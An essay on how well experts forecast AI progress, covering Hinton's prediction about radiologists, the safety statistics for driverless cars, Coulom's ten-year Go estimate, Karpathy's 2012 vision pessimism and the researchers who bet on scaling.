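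Google's project, by then a company called Waymo, opened driverless rides to the general public in 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) puts the number of cities at 14 in September 2026. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, its most in any month there, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The service areas are still small, and a teenager in most of the United States still needs a licence to get around by car alone. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 3,600 cars in total and about 130 square kilometres of coverage in Houston.

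In November 2016, Andrew Ng, who then led AI at Baidu, wrote in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* that AI could probably automate, "either now or in the near future", any mental task that takes most people under a second. His examples were spotting suspicious behaviour on security video, judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts online. The last was a good prediction, since machines now make more than 90% of moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram. The pedestrian judgement took longer to automate, because a car has to get it right almost every time.

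In his Reddit session of November 2014, Hinton named video and text as the most exciting areas of the next five years, according to KDnuggets. His hope that a program would be able to narrate a YouTube video by the end of that time was also premature. In 2019 programs could caption short clips, but often did it badly. In February 2024, a little over four years after Hinton's five years were up, Google showed its Gemini 1.5 model answering questions about the plot of a 44-minute silent film. This was close to what Hinton had described, though it was the company's own demonstration.

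### Rare cases and average scores

CheXNet, a network released in 2017, soon after Hinton's remark about radiologists, seemed to prove him right. It had trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays and detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Deena Mousa explains in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* why this and many similar results changed so little in hospitals. Most of these models detect only one condition in one type of image. Their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a different hospital, where equipment and data recording differ slightly. Developers may not discover this before they sell the product. Among models from 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from only one hospital.

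The test images are also easier than those in clinical practice. Researchers tend to keep scans that experts agree on and leave out those that are dark, blurred or taken from an odd angle. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding, because staples leave bright streaks in the image.

An average score can hide failures on rare cases. If 1% of scans show an unusual condition, a model that misses all of them and reads the rest correctly scores 99%.

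Driving has even more unusual cases. Urmson showed his audience a recording of a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck in circles on a road in Mountain View. The car slowed down and drove on safely, but nobody would have thought to put that scene in a test. Engineers can't list such events in advance, so they have to find them by driving.

People are bad at watching for a machine's mistakes when it is usually right. In 2013 Google lent experimental cars to 100 employees and told them to keep paying attention. While his car was doing 65 miles an hour, one man turned round to get a laptop and a cable out of his bag so he could charge his phone. Urmson concluded that drivers become less reliable as the technology improves.

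Radiologists had a similar experience earlier with software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. In a 2004 trial, specialists who used it found barely half of the cancers, while a second group who read the same films without it found 68%. When the software failed to mark a cancer, many doctors seem to have assumed the film was clean. A large study of American clinics, published in 2007, nine years before Hinton spoke, found that those adopting the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer.

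That software was much cruder than a deep network, and newer tools seem to do better. Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* mentions a Swedish study from 2026 in which women who had AI-assisted screening were less likely to be diagnosed with cancer between screenings. Still, the history of mammography software was a reason in 2016 to doubt that a good test result would quickly change hospital practice.

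### How many miles would show that a car is safe

Urmson also explained how reliable a driverless car has to be. American drivers make a mistake that leads to an accident about once every 100,000 miles. A self-driving system makes about ten decisions a second, or roughly 1,000 per mile, so to match human drivers it can make no more than about one disastrous decision in 100 million.

Ordinary test sets are too small to measure the error rate Urmson needed, about one in 100 million. If a system classified 100,000 images, the size of the ImageNet contest's test set, without a mistake, its true error rate could still be 3 in 100,000, which is 3,000 times too high. The best ImageNet entry of 2017 got more than 2% wrong.

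Ng's example of the security guard has a milder version of the same problem. Kras's *AI is the new electricity* quotes a talk in which Ng called his rule "highly imperfect" but argued that a guard's work is largely a string of one-second judgements, so AI could probably do much of it. An eight-hour shift has 28,800 seconds, so a system that made one judgement per second and was right 99.9% of the time would make about 29 mistakes per shift. The employer would have to decide what to do about each one.

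For cars, the most important number is deaths, and these are so rare that test driving can hardly measure them. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked this out in 2016. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless car had exactly the same death rate r, the probability of its driving n miles without a death would be

e^(−rn)

To be 95% confident that the car is no worse than people, its makers need this probability to fall to 5%, so that a clean record would be unlikely if the car were as dangerous as a human driver:

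n = ln(20) / r = 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour covers about 22 million miles a year, so it would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles, even if the car really was safer than a human driver. Strictly speaking, the count should also start again whenever engineers make a major change to the software.

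Urmson's team was simulating three million miles a day, enough to reach 275 million in about three months. But a simulator contains only the situations its designers have thought of or recorded. Showing that the cars are safe requires a large fleet on real roads, and a company can't responsibly run one until it has good evidence that they are safe. Waymo dealt with this by expanding slowly. A fleet of 3,600 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would cover 275 million miles in about 17 months.

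The problem is much smaller for ordinary accidents. At Urmson's rate of one per 100,000 miles, 300,000 miles without an accident would give the same confidence. A company can therefore learn quite early whether its cars have fewer minor crashes than human drivers do, but it has to wait much longer to make the same comparison for deaths.

### What else radiologists do

Even a perfect scan-reading system would not do a radiologist's whole job. Mousa cites a 2012 study in which staff radiologists at three hospitals spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors and teaching.

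In a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, Hinton said his forecast about radiologists was wrong partly because he had based his idea of the job on a former student with a medical degree. The student "didn't particularly like people" and took a job in which he only interpreted scans.

His student may be less unusual than the 2012 study suggests. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work from home, reading images all day and rarely meeting patients. Automating the reading would remove most of their job.

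The law also requires a doctor's involvement. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Malpractice insurers often exclude diagnoses made by software alone, because one faulty program could harm many patients. Developers also need new approval when they retrain a model, so the products in hospitals tend to lag behind the best models.

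Regulators and insurers set these rules partly in response to the weaknesses that the hospital tests revealed, so Hinton misjudged the technology as well as the bureaucracy. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a few systems work without a doctor. One of them, IDx-DR, screens for eye damage from diabetes and has to reject photographs that are too poor to judge. The same standard would be hard to meet for most other scans.

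### Cheaper scans and more of them

Hinton's other reason, which he put first in the June 2026 interview, was that demand for health care is elastic, meaning people use a lot more of it when it gets cheaper. If AI helps radiologists read scans faster, each scan costs less and doctors order more.

Technology had made radiologists more productive before. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists' productivity at Vancouver General Hospital rose within a year by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans. No radiologists lost their jobs. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%. Whole-body CT scans, once reserved for exceptional injuries, became common because the results arrived quickly enough to be useful.

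How far demand can protect jobs depends on how much of the work AI takes over. The table shows how many more scans doctors would have to order to keep every radiologist busy if AI did all the reading and a radiologist's other work grew in proportion to the number of scans.

| Share of time now spent reading | Work left per scan | Extra scans needed |
|---|---|---|
| 36% (the 2012 study) | 64% | 56% |
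| 60% | 40% | 150% |
| 90% (a home-based reader) | 10% | 900% |

Demand could plausibly grow by 56%, given what happened between 2000 and 2008, but not by 900%. Elastic demand would therefore not protect the job of someone who only reads scans.

Hinton's two reasons why radiologists might keep their jobs are sound, but they apply only after AI has taken over the reading of scans. That has not happened, so they don't explain why his forecast failed. The first part to fail was his prediction about AI, his own subject. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that only 48% of radiologists used AI at all. Caseloads did rise by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, but an ageing population and wider insurance coverage account for part of that. So far, radiologists have kept their work mainly because the software is too narrow and unreliable to do it alone, and because the law does not allow it to be used that way.

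### Why robots and some games were slow

Ng's one-second rule applied only if the system had a huge amount of data. He estimated that a program that tags photographs needs up to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures, and a speech recogniser needs tens of thousands of hours of recordings. This condition largely explains why the 2016 survey's predicted date for robots folding laundry was too early. A person decides where to grip a shirt in well under a second, but robots had hardly any data from which to learn to do the same.

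People had put billions of photographs and pages of text online for their own reasons, and AI companies could collect them cheaply. But nobody had been recording the grip and finger movements of people folding clothes. To get that data, a company has to buy robots and pay people to guide them. Even a robot that handled one garment a minute without stopping would need more than two years to collect 1.2 million examples, the number of training images in the ImageNet contest.

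In 2024 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot that could take clothes out of a dryer and fold them, after training on about 10,000 hours of robot recordings. That is a large collection for robotics, but one robot working continuously could record it in little more than a year.

Simulation helps robots less than it helped AlphaGo Zero, which could play millions of games against itself in a few days because a computer can reproduce the rules of Go exactly. A shirt can crumple in countless ways, and a robot that has practised on simulated cloth may fail when real cloth stretches or slips a little differently. Hands are also harder to control than cars. Urmson pointed out that driving takes two numbers, one for the steering wheel and one for the brake or accelerator, whereas a pair of robot arms typically needs about 14. Cars also have the advantage that they can collect data while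 people drive them to work.

Games should have been easier, since a computer can run them at high speed, and AlphaGo's victory shortly before the survey made that seem likely. But Go always starts from the same empty board, while the survey question about Angry Birds concerned a program that could beat the best players on new levels. Practice on old levels is only partly useful, because each new level has a different tower and a shot that misses by a few pixels can bring down a different part of it.

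Progress in StarCraft came closer to the forecast. By 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players, but it still did not consistently beat the best of them when DeepMind turned to other work.

### Were the forecasts only early?

AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he has also said that he was off by about a factor of three, which would extend his five-year forecast to around 2031.

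This defence works well for the video forecast, which named a specific ability that AI later gained, and it also works for driving. Cars now carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, as someone who heard Urmson in 2015 might have concluded they would, and this did not take the several decades a sceptic might have expected. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, an essay critical of AI researchers' predictions, notes that engineering products often take five to ten years to get from a successful prototype to the mass market. Waymo's progress since 2015 has been slower than that, but not by much.

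The defence is only partly convincing for radiology. Smithsonian magazine acknowledges that AI now matches or exceeds radiologists on some images. By early 2026 the FDA had cleared about 1,400 AI medical devices, about three-quarters of them for radiology. In 2016 only 25 AI radiology products were on the American market, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026).

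A machine can be better than a doctor and still not be a good replacement for one. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz imagines a tool that finds 95% of the nodules in a lung scan, when radiologists find 90%. If the two made their mistakes independently, both would miss only 0.5% of nodules (0.05 × 0.10), so a hospital that used both would miss a tenth as many as one that relied on the machine alone. In practice the benefit is smaller, because some nodules are hard for everyone and doctors may trust the machine too much. Hinton's comparison of AI's accuracy with a radiologist's was therefore the wrong way to decide whether hospitals still needed radiologists.

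Timing also matters more when a forecast comes with advice. Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over image-based diagnosis from his advice to stop training radiologists. A prediction that comes true ten years late may still be a good one, but following the advice would have done serious harm. Training a radiologist takes five or six years after medical school, so hospitals couldn't have quickly made up for the missed years of training.

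If American programmes had followed the advice starting in 2017, they would have admitted about 1,000 fewer trainees a year. The first of those trainees would have started work as radiologists around 2022 or 2023, so by the end of 2026 the country would have had some 4,000 to 5,000 fewer radiologists. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted only 31,960 in employment in May 2023. Programmes didn't follow the advice, but some students may have. A doctor writing in The New Republic knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions.

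Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists handling a few very tricky cases. In a June 2026 interview, he said he didn't know for sure whether there would then be more radiologists or fewer.

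## How closeness to the work shaped judgement

Hinton and Urmson knew their technology as well as anyone, but they expected too much of it too soon. Other researchers who were just as close to the work expected too little. In October 2012, the month in which Krizhevsky presented the ImageNet result in Florence, a Stanford doctoral student named Andrej Karpathy wrote that computers were hopelessly far from understanding a photograph. In 2014 a programmer who had written a leading Go program thought it would take about ten more years for a computer to beat the best players, and it took less than two. A few insiders expected larger networks to achieve a great deal. All of these people were close to some part of the work, so which part they were close to matters more than closeness alone in explaining who was right.

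### A photograph of Barack Obama

The photograph shows a man weighing himself while President Obama, behind him, quietly presses a foot on the scale. In *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, Karpathy (2012) listed what a viewer has to work out to get the joke. The table groups his points and shows when software could first do something similar.

| What the viewer works out | When software could do something similar |
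|---|---|
| One of the men is Obama | 2014, when Facebook's DeepFace matched faces about as well as people |
| Several people are standing in a hallway | 2014–2015, when programs could caption ordinary photographs |
| Some of the people are reflections | 2019, with a network trained specially to find mirrors |
| Obama's foot is resting lightly on the scale, in three dimensions | Still a weak point of general models around 2025 |
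| The scale will read too high, the man doesn't know why, and the onlookers find this funny | 2022–2023, with general models of text and images |

Karpathy himself got one detail wrong. The room was a volleyball locker room at the University of Texas, according to *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (Eversberg, 2024).

Most of the difficulty is in the last row of the table. In April 2022 DeepMind's *Flamingo* (2022) joined an image network to the Chinchilla language model and trained new layers between them to predict the text that accompanies pictures. In examples its makers selected, Flamingo could identify what was odd about a picture or infer that someone was angry, although it sometimes gave answers that fitted the question but not the image. Azerbayev's university lecture *Flamingo* (2023) presented the model as progress towards tasks like Karpathy's. In March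 2023 the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included a picture of chicken nuggets laid out like a map of the world, with a caption about the beauty of the earth from space. GPT-4 explained the joke correctly.

That was ten and a half years after Karpathy's post. His photograph and explanation had been online the whole time, so unfamiliar jokes make a fairer test. Early results on those were mixed. A later version of *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) added GPT-4, and all three judges preferred the model's explanation of a *New Yorker* cartoon to a person's in only 8 of 130 cases. Recognising a joke is easier than explaining one. *Are MLMs Trapped in the Visual Room?* (2025) reports that two models were about 88% accurate at picking out the humorous half of 100 Reddit posts.

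Karpathy's judgement about method is easier to fault than his forecast, since he gave no date and ten years is arguably "very, very far". He had seen people argue that a learning algorithm and much more data would be enough, and he thought they were missing something crucial. He found it "seemingly inescapable" that computers might also need bodies and years of experience in the world. GPT-4 had no body, and OpenAI announced it as a milestone in "scaling up deep learning" (quoted on Simon Willison's blog, 2023). Karpathy had also asked how anyone could even begin to gather data on how a scale works, and he mentioned text as a possible source only with a "maybe". People had been writing about scales, weight and embarrassment for centuries, and much of that writing was online.

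He was right to pick out the three-dimensional parts of the scene as a separate difficulty. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* finds that general models handle meaning better than geometry but do worse than specialised vision systems at both.

Karpathy was pessimistic even though he had worked with people who believed in scale. His old Stanford web page lists internships at Google on large-scale learning from YouTube videos, and his publications include a 2012 paper with Adam Coates and Andrew Ng, who were among the most committed believers. Two years after his gloomy post, he and Fei-Fei Li built one of the first good captioning systems.

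### Ten years for Go

Rémi Coulom, the French computer scientist who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, had already transformed his field once. In 2006 he introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing many partly random games from the resulting position and counting the wins. The program repeats this thousands of times and has to decide which move to examine next. A common rule picks the move with the highest value of

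w/n + c × √(ln N / n)

where the move has won w of its n trial games, N is the number of trial games for all moves together, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the program has played 100 games. A move that won 30 of 50 scores 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90, and one that won 4 of 10 scores 0.40 + 0.68 = 1.08. The program tries the second move next, since it has less evidence about it.

This method made Go programs far stronger, but they still needed a handicap of extra stones at the start to beat professionals. In 2008 a program won with nine extra stones, and in 2012 another won with four. In March 2014 Crazy Stone beat the professional Norimoto Yoda, again with four. Alan Levinovitz, who covered that event for *Wired*, asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom said, and added that he did not like to make predictions.

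The estimate was cautious but sensible. Programs had gained five stones between 2008 and 2014, and at that pace the last four would have taken about five years. But they had made all of that gain by 2012, so progress seemed to be slowing. Other specialists also expected progress to come from search. Two months later, in *Go-bot, go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) looked to randomness as the way to master the game.

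DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0 in October 2015. Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the result in January in *AlphaGo*, and the program beat Lee Sedol in March. Google's *AlphaGo* noted that before this program, computers had played Go only as well as amateurs. The new parts, according to Atlas Obscura's *Finally, A Computer Beat a Human Champion in the Game of Go*, were a "policy network", which learned from human games and suggested a few promising moves, and a "value network", which estimated who was ahead. AlphaGo still ran Coulom's tree search around these networks.

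Coulom therefore had half the solution, and the other half came from image recognition. A Go position is a 19-by-19 grid, like a small picture, and a convolutional network can learn to recognise good shapes in it. In December 2014, seven months after the *Wired* article, researchers at DeepMind and Google, including Sutskever, published a network that predicted an expert's next move 55% of the time. Coulom might have given a different answer if he had been asked again then.

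Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue, had made a similar forecast in 2007, when he predicted that a machine would reach world-champion level at Go within ten years. He was right about the date but wrong to think the machine would win by brute-force search, as Deep Blue had. Coulom's date was less accurate, even though he understood Go programs better than Hsu did.

### The insiders who believed in scale

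In *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*, a letter from late 2024, Ng recalls that scaling was controversial, that he was "on the fringe", and that around 2008 Yoshua Bengio advised him to work on inventing algorithms instead. There seems to be no record of that conversation from the time, but other parts of his account are easier to check. Ng presented work on training networks with GPUs in 2008, and the diagram that he says convinced him about scaling, made by Coates and Honglak Lee, matches a 2011 paper by the three of them. The diagram shows that several kinds of network recognise images better as the number of learned features grows.

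Those networks had a single layer and at most 1,600 features, so extending that curve to deep networks on Google's computers was a bold step. The first big result came in 2012, when Google Brain, the group Ng had started, used 16,000 processor cores to train a network with a billion connections on ten million unlabelled frames from YouTube. One unit learned to respond to cats. Ng was right that size mattered, but he had not yet found the best use for it. AlexNet, which came a few months later and used labels and two GPUs, had far more influence on the field.

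In a recorded talk at the NIPS conference in December 2014, Sutskever presented a translation system and made a more general argument. Neurons fire perhaps 100 times a second, so anything a person can do in a tenth of a second takes only about ten steps in sequence. A large network with ten layers should therefore be able to do it too. With a big enough dataset and a big enough network, he concluded, "success is guaranteed". This was a stronger claim than almost anyone else was making, but it applies to quick perception, not to long proofs. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that the independent writer Gwern Branwen began in 2020, quotes a more sweeping remark Sutskever made in the summer of 2019: "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things."

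Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, is the only one of the four who published dates early. In a 2011 interview he gave a 10% chance that AI would be roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming by 2018, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050. He also gave 2028 on his blog. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave a 50% chance of reaching their more demanding milestone by 2061. With two years left until 2028, Legg's date looks much better than theirs, above all for mathematics and programming. He was right to base his forecast on the growth of computing power, but he also expected discoveries about the brain to supply the designs, and today's language models owe little to them.

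Of the cases in this section, Dario Amodei's depends most on later recollection. In 2017, at OpenAI, he wrote an internal memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". OpenAI did not publish it at the time, so outsiders know it mainly from his later descriptions. By his account, he argued in it that clever techniques matter little compared with a few ingredients, including computation, the amount and quality of data, the length of training and an objective that keeps working at any size. His earlier work is good evidence that he had reason to think so. In 2015 he was the first-named author of a Baidu paper on speech recognition, which found that ten times as much training data cut the error rate by about 40%.

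Ng, Sutskever and Amodei had all watched similar systems improve with size. Training a network at several sizes shows a researcher how quickly it improves as it grows, which can't be learned from studying the mistakes of a single network. This experience probably accounts for some of their confidence. It can't be the whole explanation, because Karpathy had worked with the people who drew Ng's curve and still thought in 2012 that more data would not be enough.

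### Seeing failures every day

People who build systems spend most of their time on what goes wrong. Karpathy complained that existing vision research was "specific, disconnected, and only half works". In *Helping robots see the big picture* (Bohannon, 2014), the AI researcher Scott Phoenix recommends that anyone who wants to see the state of the art watch a video of a robot making a sandwich, in which the robot eventually picks up a slice of bread and drops it on the toaster. For *Just how close are we to solving vision?* (2016), Piekniewski ran a leading ImageNet network on video he had filmed in streets and corridors, and concluded that the field was "barely scratching the surface".

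Gwern quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave a version of this explanation in 1998. Moravec noted that Garry Kasparov sensed an "alien intelligence" in Deep Blue while its engineers saw only a machine, and he predicted that the engineers who knew advanced robots best would be the last to believe they had minds. The example supports Moravec less than it seems to, because one of Deep Blue's builders later told the writer Nate Silver that a move that unsettled Kasparov had come from a software bug.

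Daily contact with failure does not reliably make people pessimistic either. Urmson's team was not pessimistic, though its work included logging its cars' mistakes. OpenAI's Greg Brockman, whose colleagues were training a program to play the video game Dota 2, recalled that "we kept waiting to hit a wall" and never did. The failures were still informative about some questions. Piekniewski's street films were a good guide to how long it would be before a car could rely on neural networks, even though they didn't indicate well what the networks would eventually recognise.

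### A favourite idea as the missing piece

Researchers often think that AI needs whatever they are working on. Hinton, who was working on capsules, is an example. Convolutional networks usually include pooling layers, which keep only the strongest response in each small area of an image and discard its exact position. Hinton wrote on Reddit in 2014 that pooling was "a big mistake" and its success "a disaster", because a network needs to represent how the parts of an object fit together.

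In Hinton's alternative, a small group of units called a capsule represents each part of an object. The capsule outputs a vector, which is a list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow. The arrow's length gives the probability that the part is present, and its direction describes the part's position and angle. Capsules for a nose and a mouth each predict where the whole face should be. If their predictions agree, the network strengthens the connections from both to the face capsule. Hinton and two colleagues got this working in 2017, with an error of only 0.25% on handwritten digits. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the error was 10.6%, compared with about 3% for the best ordinary networks. Few researchers adopted capsules, and computer vision improved without them.

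Other researchers also favoured approaches close to their own work. LeCun put unsupervised learning, which his laboratory studied, first on his list of missing pieces, and Marcus recommended the symbols he had defended since the 1990s. According to Gwern, DeepMind believed it had to find the brain's algorithms one module at a time, a view that suited a company with many neuroscientists.

But while a researcher's attachment to an idea predicts which forecast they will make, it is a poor guide to whether the forecast will come true. The believers in scale were also promoting their own research programme, and they turned out to be right. LeCun's prediction about learning without labels was right in outline too.

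Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, describe a broader form of the same bias in *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* They argue that the field has a "central dogma" that the same networks and algorithms will work on a new problem if they are given new training examples. People who believe this pay too little attention to how problems differ. In face recognition the right answer is visible in the picture, but whether someone will commit a crime or do well in a job depends on events that have not happened yet, and complex models predict these outcomes hardly better than simple statistical ones.

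That explains Hinton's view of radiology well, but it does not explain why others underrated deep learning, including Karpathy, Chollet and the survey respondents who expected AI to take until 2051 to do well on the Putnam exam. Narayanan and Kapoor were also writing before ChatGPT, and they treated the belief that existing methods mostly needed more hardware as part of the hype. For mathematics and programming, that belief was closer to the truth than they allowed, although reasoning training also mattered.

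### Old promises

AI researchers have a long record of embarrassing forecasts, and they know the stories. In 1966 Seymour Papert of MIT planned for a group of students to solve much of computer vision in one summer. A researcher who has heard many such stories may discount every new promise. Karpathy has described doing something like this. In an October 2025 interview, excerpted in *Andrej Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025), he said that he had developed an intuition from about 15 years of seeing how predictions turned out, and that artificial general intelligence "just feels like a decade" away. His bar was high, since he meant agents that could work like an employee or an intern, as Simon Willison's blog explains in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). It is too early to judge his forecast, though he chose the same round number, a decade, as Coulom and Hsu.

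However, memories of broken promises are a poor explanation of what happened in 2012. Karpathy had only recently begun his doctorate and had few such memories, while Hinton had lived through decades of broken promises and was among the most hopeful people in the field. If that experience made researchers cautious, more senior respondents to the 2016 survey should have given later dates for human-level AI, but seniority did not predict their forecasts.

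Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the memory can work in the opposite direction. Neural network researchers had heard for decades that their method couldn't do various things, and they had proved the sceptics wrong. So when somebody tells them that a network can't predict job performance, they take it for another uninformed objection. The same history might make a vision researcher wary and a neural network researcher reckless, so it explains little unless we know which side a person was on.

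### Experts on the task

Coulom's case best supports a fourth explanation, that knowing a task well can keep people from seeing that a general method is about to take it over. The vision researchers of 2012 fit too, because they knew a great deal about hand-designed features and most of that knowledge stopped being useful. Narayanan and Kapoor quote an old joke from speech recognition, that performance goes up every time somebody fires a linguist. In 2019 the computer scientist Rich Sutton made the point more generally, arguing from chess, Go, vision and language that building human knowledge into AI systems holds back progress in the long run.

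Narayanan and Kapoor answer that Sutton's four areas have unusually clear goals, such as winning at chess or matching the label on an ImageNet photograph. They contrast this with a team of data scientists in car financing who struggled even to define what their model should predict. Choosing what to predict requires someone who knows the business, and more computation can't replace that knowledge.

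The cases from 2012 to 2017 suggest that both sides are partly right. Specialists were bad at judging whether a machine would ever manage a well-defined task in their field, but much better at explaining what else the job involved. A radiologist, for example, could have told Hinton what the work includes besides reading scans. Specialists' knowledge was also of some use to the researchers who succeeded, since AlphaGo learned from human games and used Coulom's search method.

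Karpathy doesn't fit this explanation. He worked on the general method himself, and he was discouraged by how much the task required. By writing out every inference needed to understand a joke, he made each one look like something an engineer would have to supply.

### Reasons to promise and reasons to sound sober

Companies use promises to raise money and hire people. Ng led AI at Baidu when he published his rule that machines could soon automate most mental tasks that take a person about a second. Marcus quoted the rule in 2018 to show how much an advocate of deep learning had claimed for it. Phoenix, who mocked the sandwich robot, ran a start-up that was selling a different approach to computer vision.

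Gwern thinks the opposite incentive did more damage. He describes people speaking in a "voice of authority", who list only the ways a new idea could fail and give no numbers that could later prove them wrong. He says eminent people spoke like this about deep learning throughout 2014–2016, and that he knows of few who have since admitted the mistake. On this view, researchers said whatever kept them respectable, so their statements were no evidence of how deep learning would develop.

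Both pressures can affect the same person. In 2015 Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and the next year he promised to automate security guards.

The 2016 survey is the best evidence against incentives as the main cause. It did not attach names to the answers, so nobody could gain a contract or lose a reputation by replying, yet respondents still put the mathematical milestones decades too late. Karpathy, a student with no investors to please, wrote that the state of the field depressed him. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are quick to criticise hype, also think self-interest doesn't fully explain it, because many deep learning researchers sincerely believe their overconfident predictions. Incentives probably affected which opinions reached the newspapers more than they affected what researchers thought.

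### Did outsiders see further?

The few people Gwern credits with foresight about deep learning were insiders, though unpopular ones. He asks who in 2010 would have predicted the next ten years of deep learning, and answers that no one would have, apart from a few "diehard connectionists". He names Moravec, Schmidhuber, Sutskever, Legg and Amodei, all of whom were or became AI or robotics researchers. His essay is often read as evidence that people further from the work judged it better, since he was an outsider who wrote scathingly about the experts, but his examples don't support that reading.

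Gwern counts himself among those who misjudged scaling. He was highly sceptical of it when he first took an interest in AI in 2004, and in 2020 he had expected the gains to be fading by about 100 billion parameters, so he was surprised by GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

Gwern's explanation for the general failure is that the argument for scale seemed sound but proved nothing. A model that could predict human writing perfectly would have to understand what people write about. But much of that understanding, like three-digit addition, hardly affects the average loss, and nobody could say in advance whether a real network would ever learn it. The network might have needed more text than exists or a different design, or it might have kept memorising facts without learning to reason. Gwern asks whether anyone predicted, with numbers, where these abilities would appear, and answers, "Not that I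 know of."

People in neighbouring fields did no better. In StatsChat's *The computer is watching* (2015), a statistician recalls that when he was a student his field did not find neural networks "terribly interesting" and thought them a bit disappointing. Some outsiders recognised the change while it was under way. In a textbook chapter reproduced as LibreTexts' *Recent progress in image recognition*, Michael Nielsen, a physicist by training, compared the computer vision results of 2011 to 2015 with the discovery of the atom. But he was describing past progress, and he declined to guess which techniques would last.

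The futurist Ray Kurzweil is a stronger candidate. He had long predicted human-level AI for 2029 by extrapolating the growth of computing power, and Legg has said Kurzweil's writing influenced him. But Kurzweil's advantage was a trend line anybody could have drawn, and he too thought the designs would come from studying the brain.

Distance is also a disadvantage, because outsiders see only what laboratories publish. In October 2020 Gwern noted that five months after GPT-3 nobody had released a model even a tenth as large, and he concluded that Google and DeepMind lacked "the courage of their convictions". DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, that November and December, but did not announce it for another year.

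### The believers nobody remembers

Sutskever has said that the missing ingredient in deep learning was "conviction", and in his letter Ng advises readers to follow their convictions, especially if they have data to support them. Both men are reasoning from researchers whose ideas worked. Suppose 100 researchers each hold an unfashionable idea with complete conviction, and five of the ideas work. An interviewer who later talks to those five will find that all five had conviction, but so did the other 95, and only 5% of the researchers with conviction were right.

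Several of the forgotten bets were even bets on scale. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts and rules by hand. He estimated in 1986 that it would take about 250,000 rules. Cyc eventually contained tens of millions of rules and facts but still lacked the common sense he wanted. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED audience that a detailed simulation of the human brain was possible within ten years. He had a supercomputer, large grants and strong conviction, but there was still no such simulation ten years later. Phoenix's company, Vicarious, hoped to reach human-like vision with designs inspired by the brain, and Alphabet bought it in 2022, after other methods had proved more successful.

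People also tend to forget the wrong predictions of forecasters who are remembered for being right. Gwern praises Moravec for predicting in 1998 that cheap computers would rival the brain in the 2020s. People much less often quote Moravec's prediction that general-purpose robots would have the intelligence of a lizard by about 2010.

Luck still does not fully explain why the believers in scale were right. Unlike Markram, Ng and Amodei had measurements that supported their views before they made their largest bets. Sutskever was right about ImageNet in 2011, about translation in 2014 and about language models after that. But these were all versions of one bet, so they are weaker evidence than three independent successes would be.

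Selection also affects which pessimists become famous. Writers repeat Coulom's "ten years" because AlphaGo made it look foolish. If DeepMind had worked on something else and no program had beaten the top Go players until 2024, few people would remember the remark, and writers would instead cite a Go programmer who had said "two years". Anecdotes can show how an insider's judgement went wrong, but measuring how often insiders are wrong, and whether anyone else does better, requires forecasts collected from whole groups before the outcome is known.

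## Specialists compared with other forecasters

Between 2012 and 2017, nobody ran a contest that scored AI specialists and outsiders on the same questions about AI. Data from those years can show whether people closer to the work predicted earlier or later dates, but not whether they were more accurate. Scored comparisons began in 2021, a year after GPT-3, when everyone had much more information, so they are indirect evidence about the earlier period. They suggest that specialists have a modest advantage in predicting AI test scores a year or two ahead, and little advantage in other forecasts.

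### Differences among researchers in 2016

In Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey, neither years in the field nor citations, both rough measures of closeness to the research, predicted when a respondent expected high-level machine intelligence. More-cited respondents gave slightly earlier dates and more senior ones slightly later dates, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance. Every respondent had published at a leading machine-learning conference, so these results compare specialists only with other specialists.

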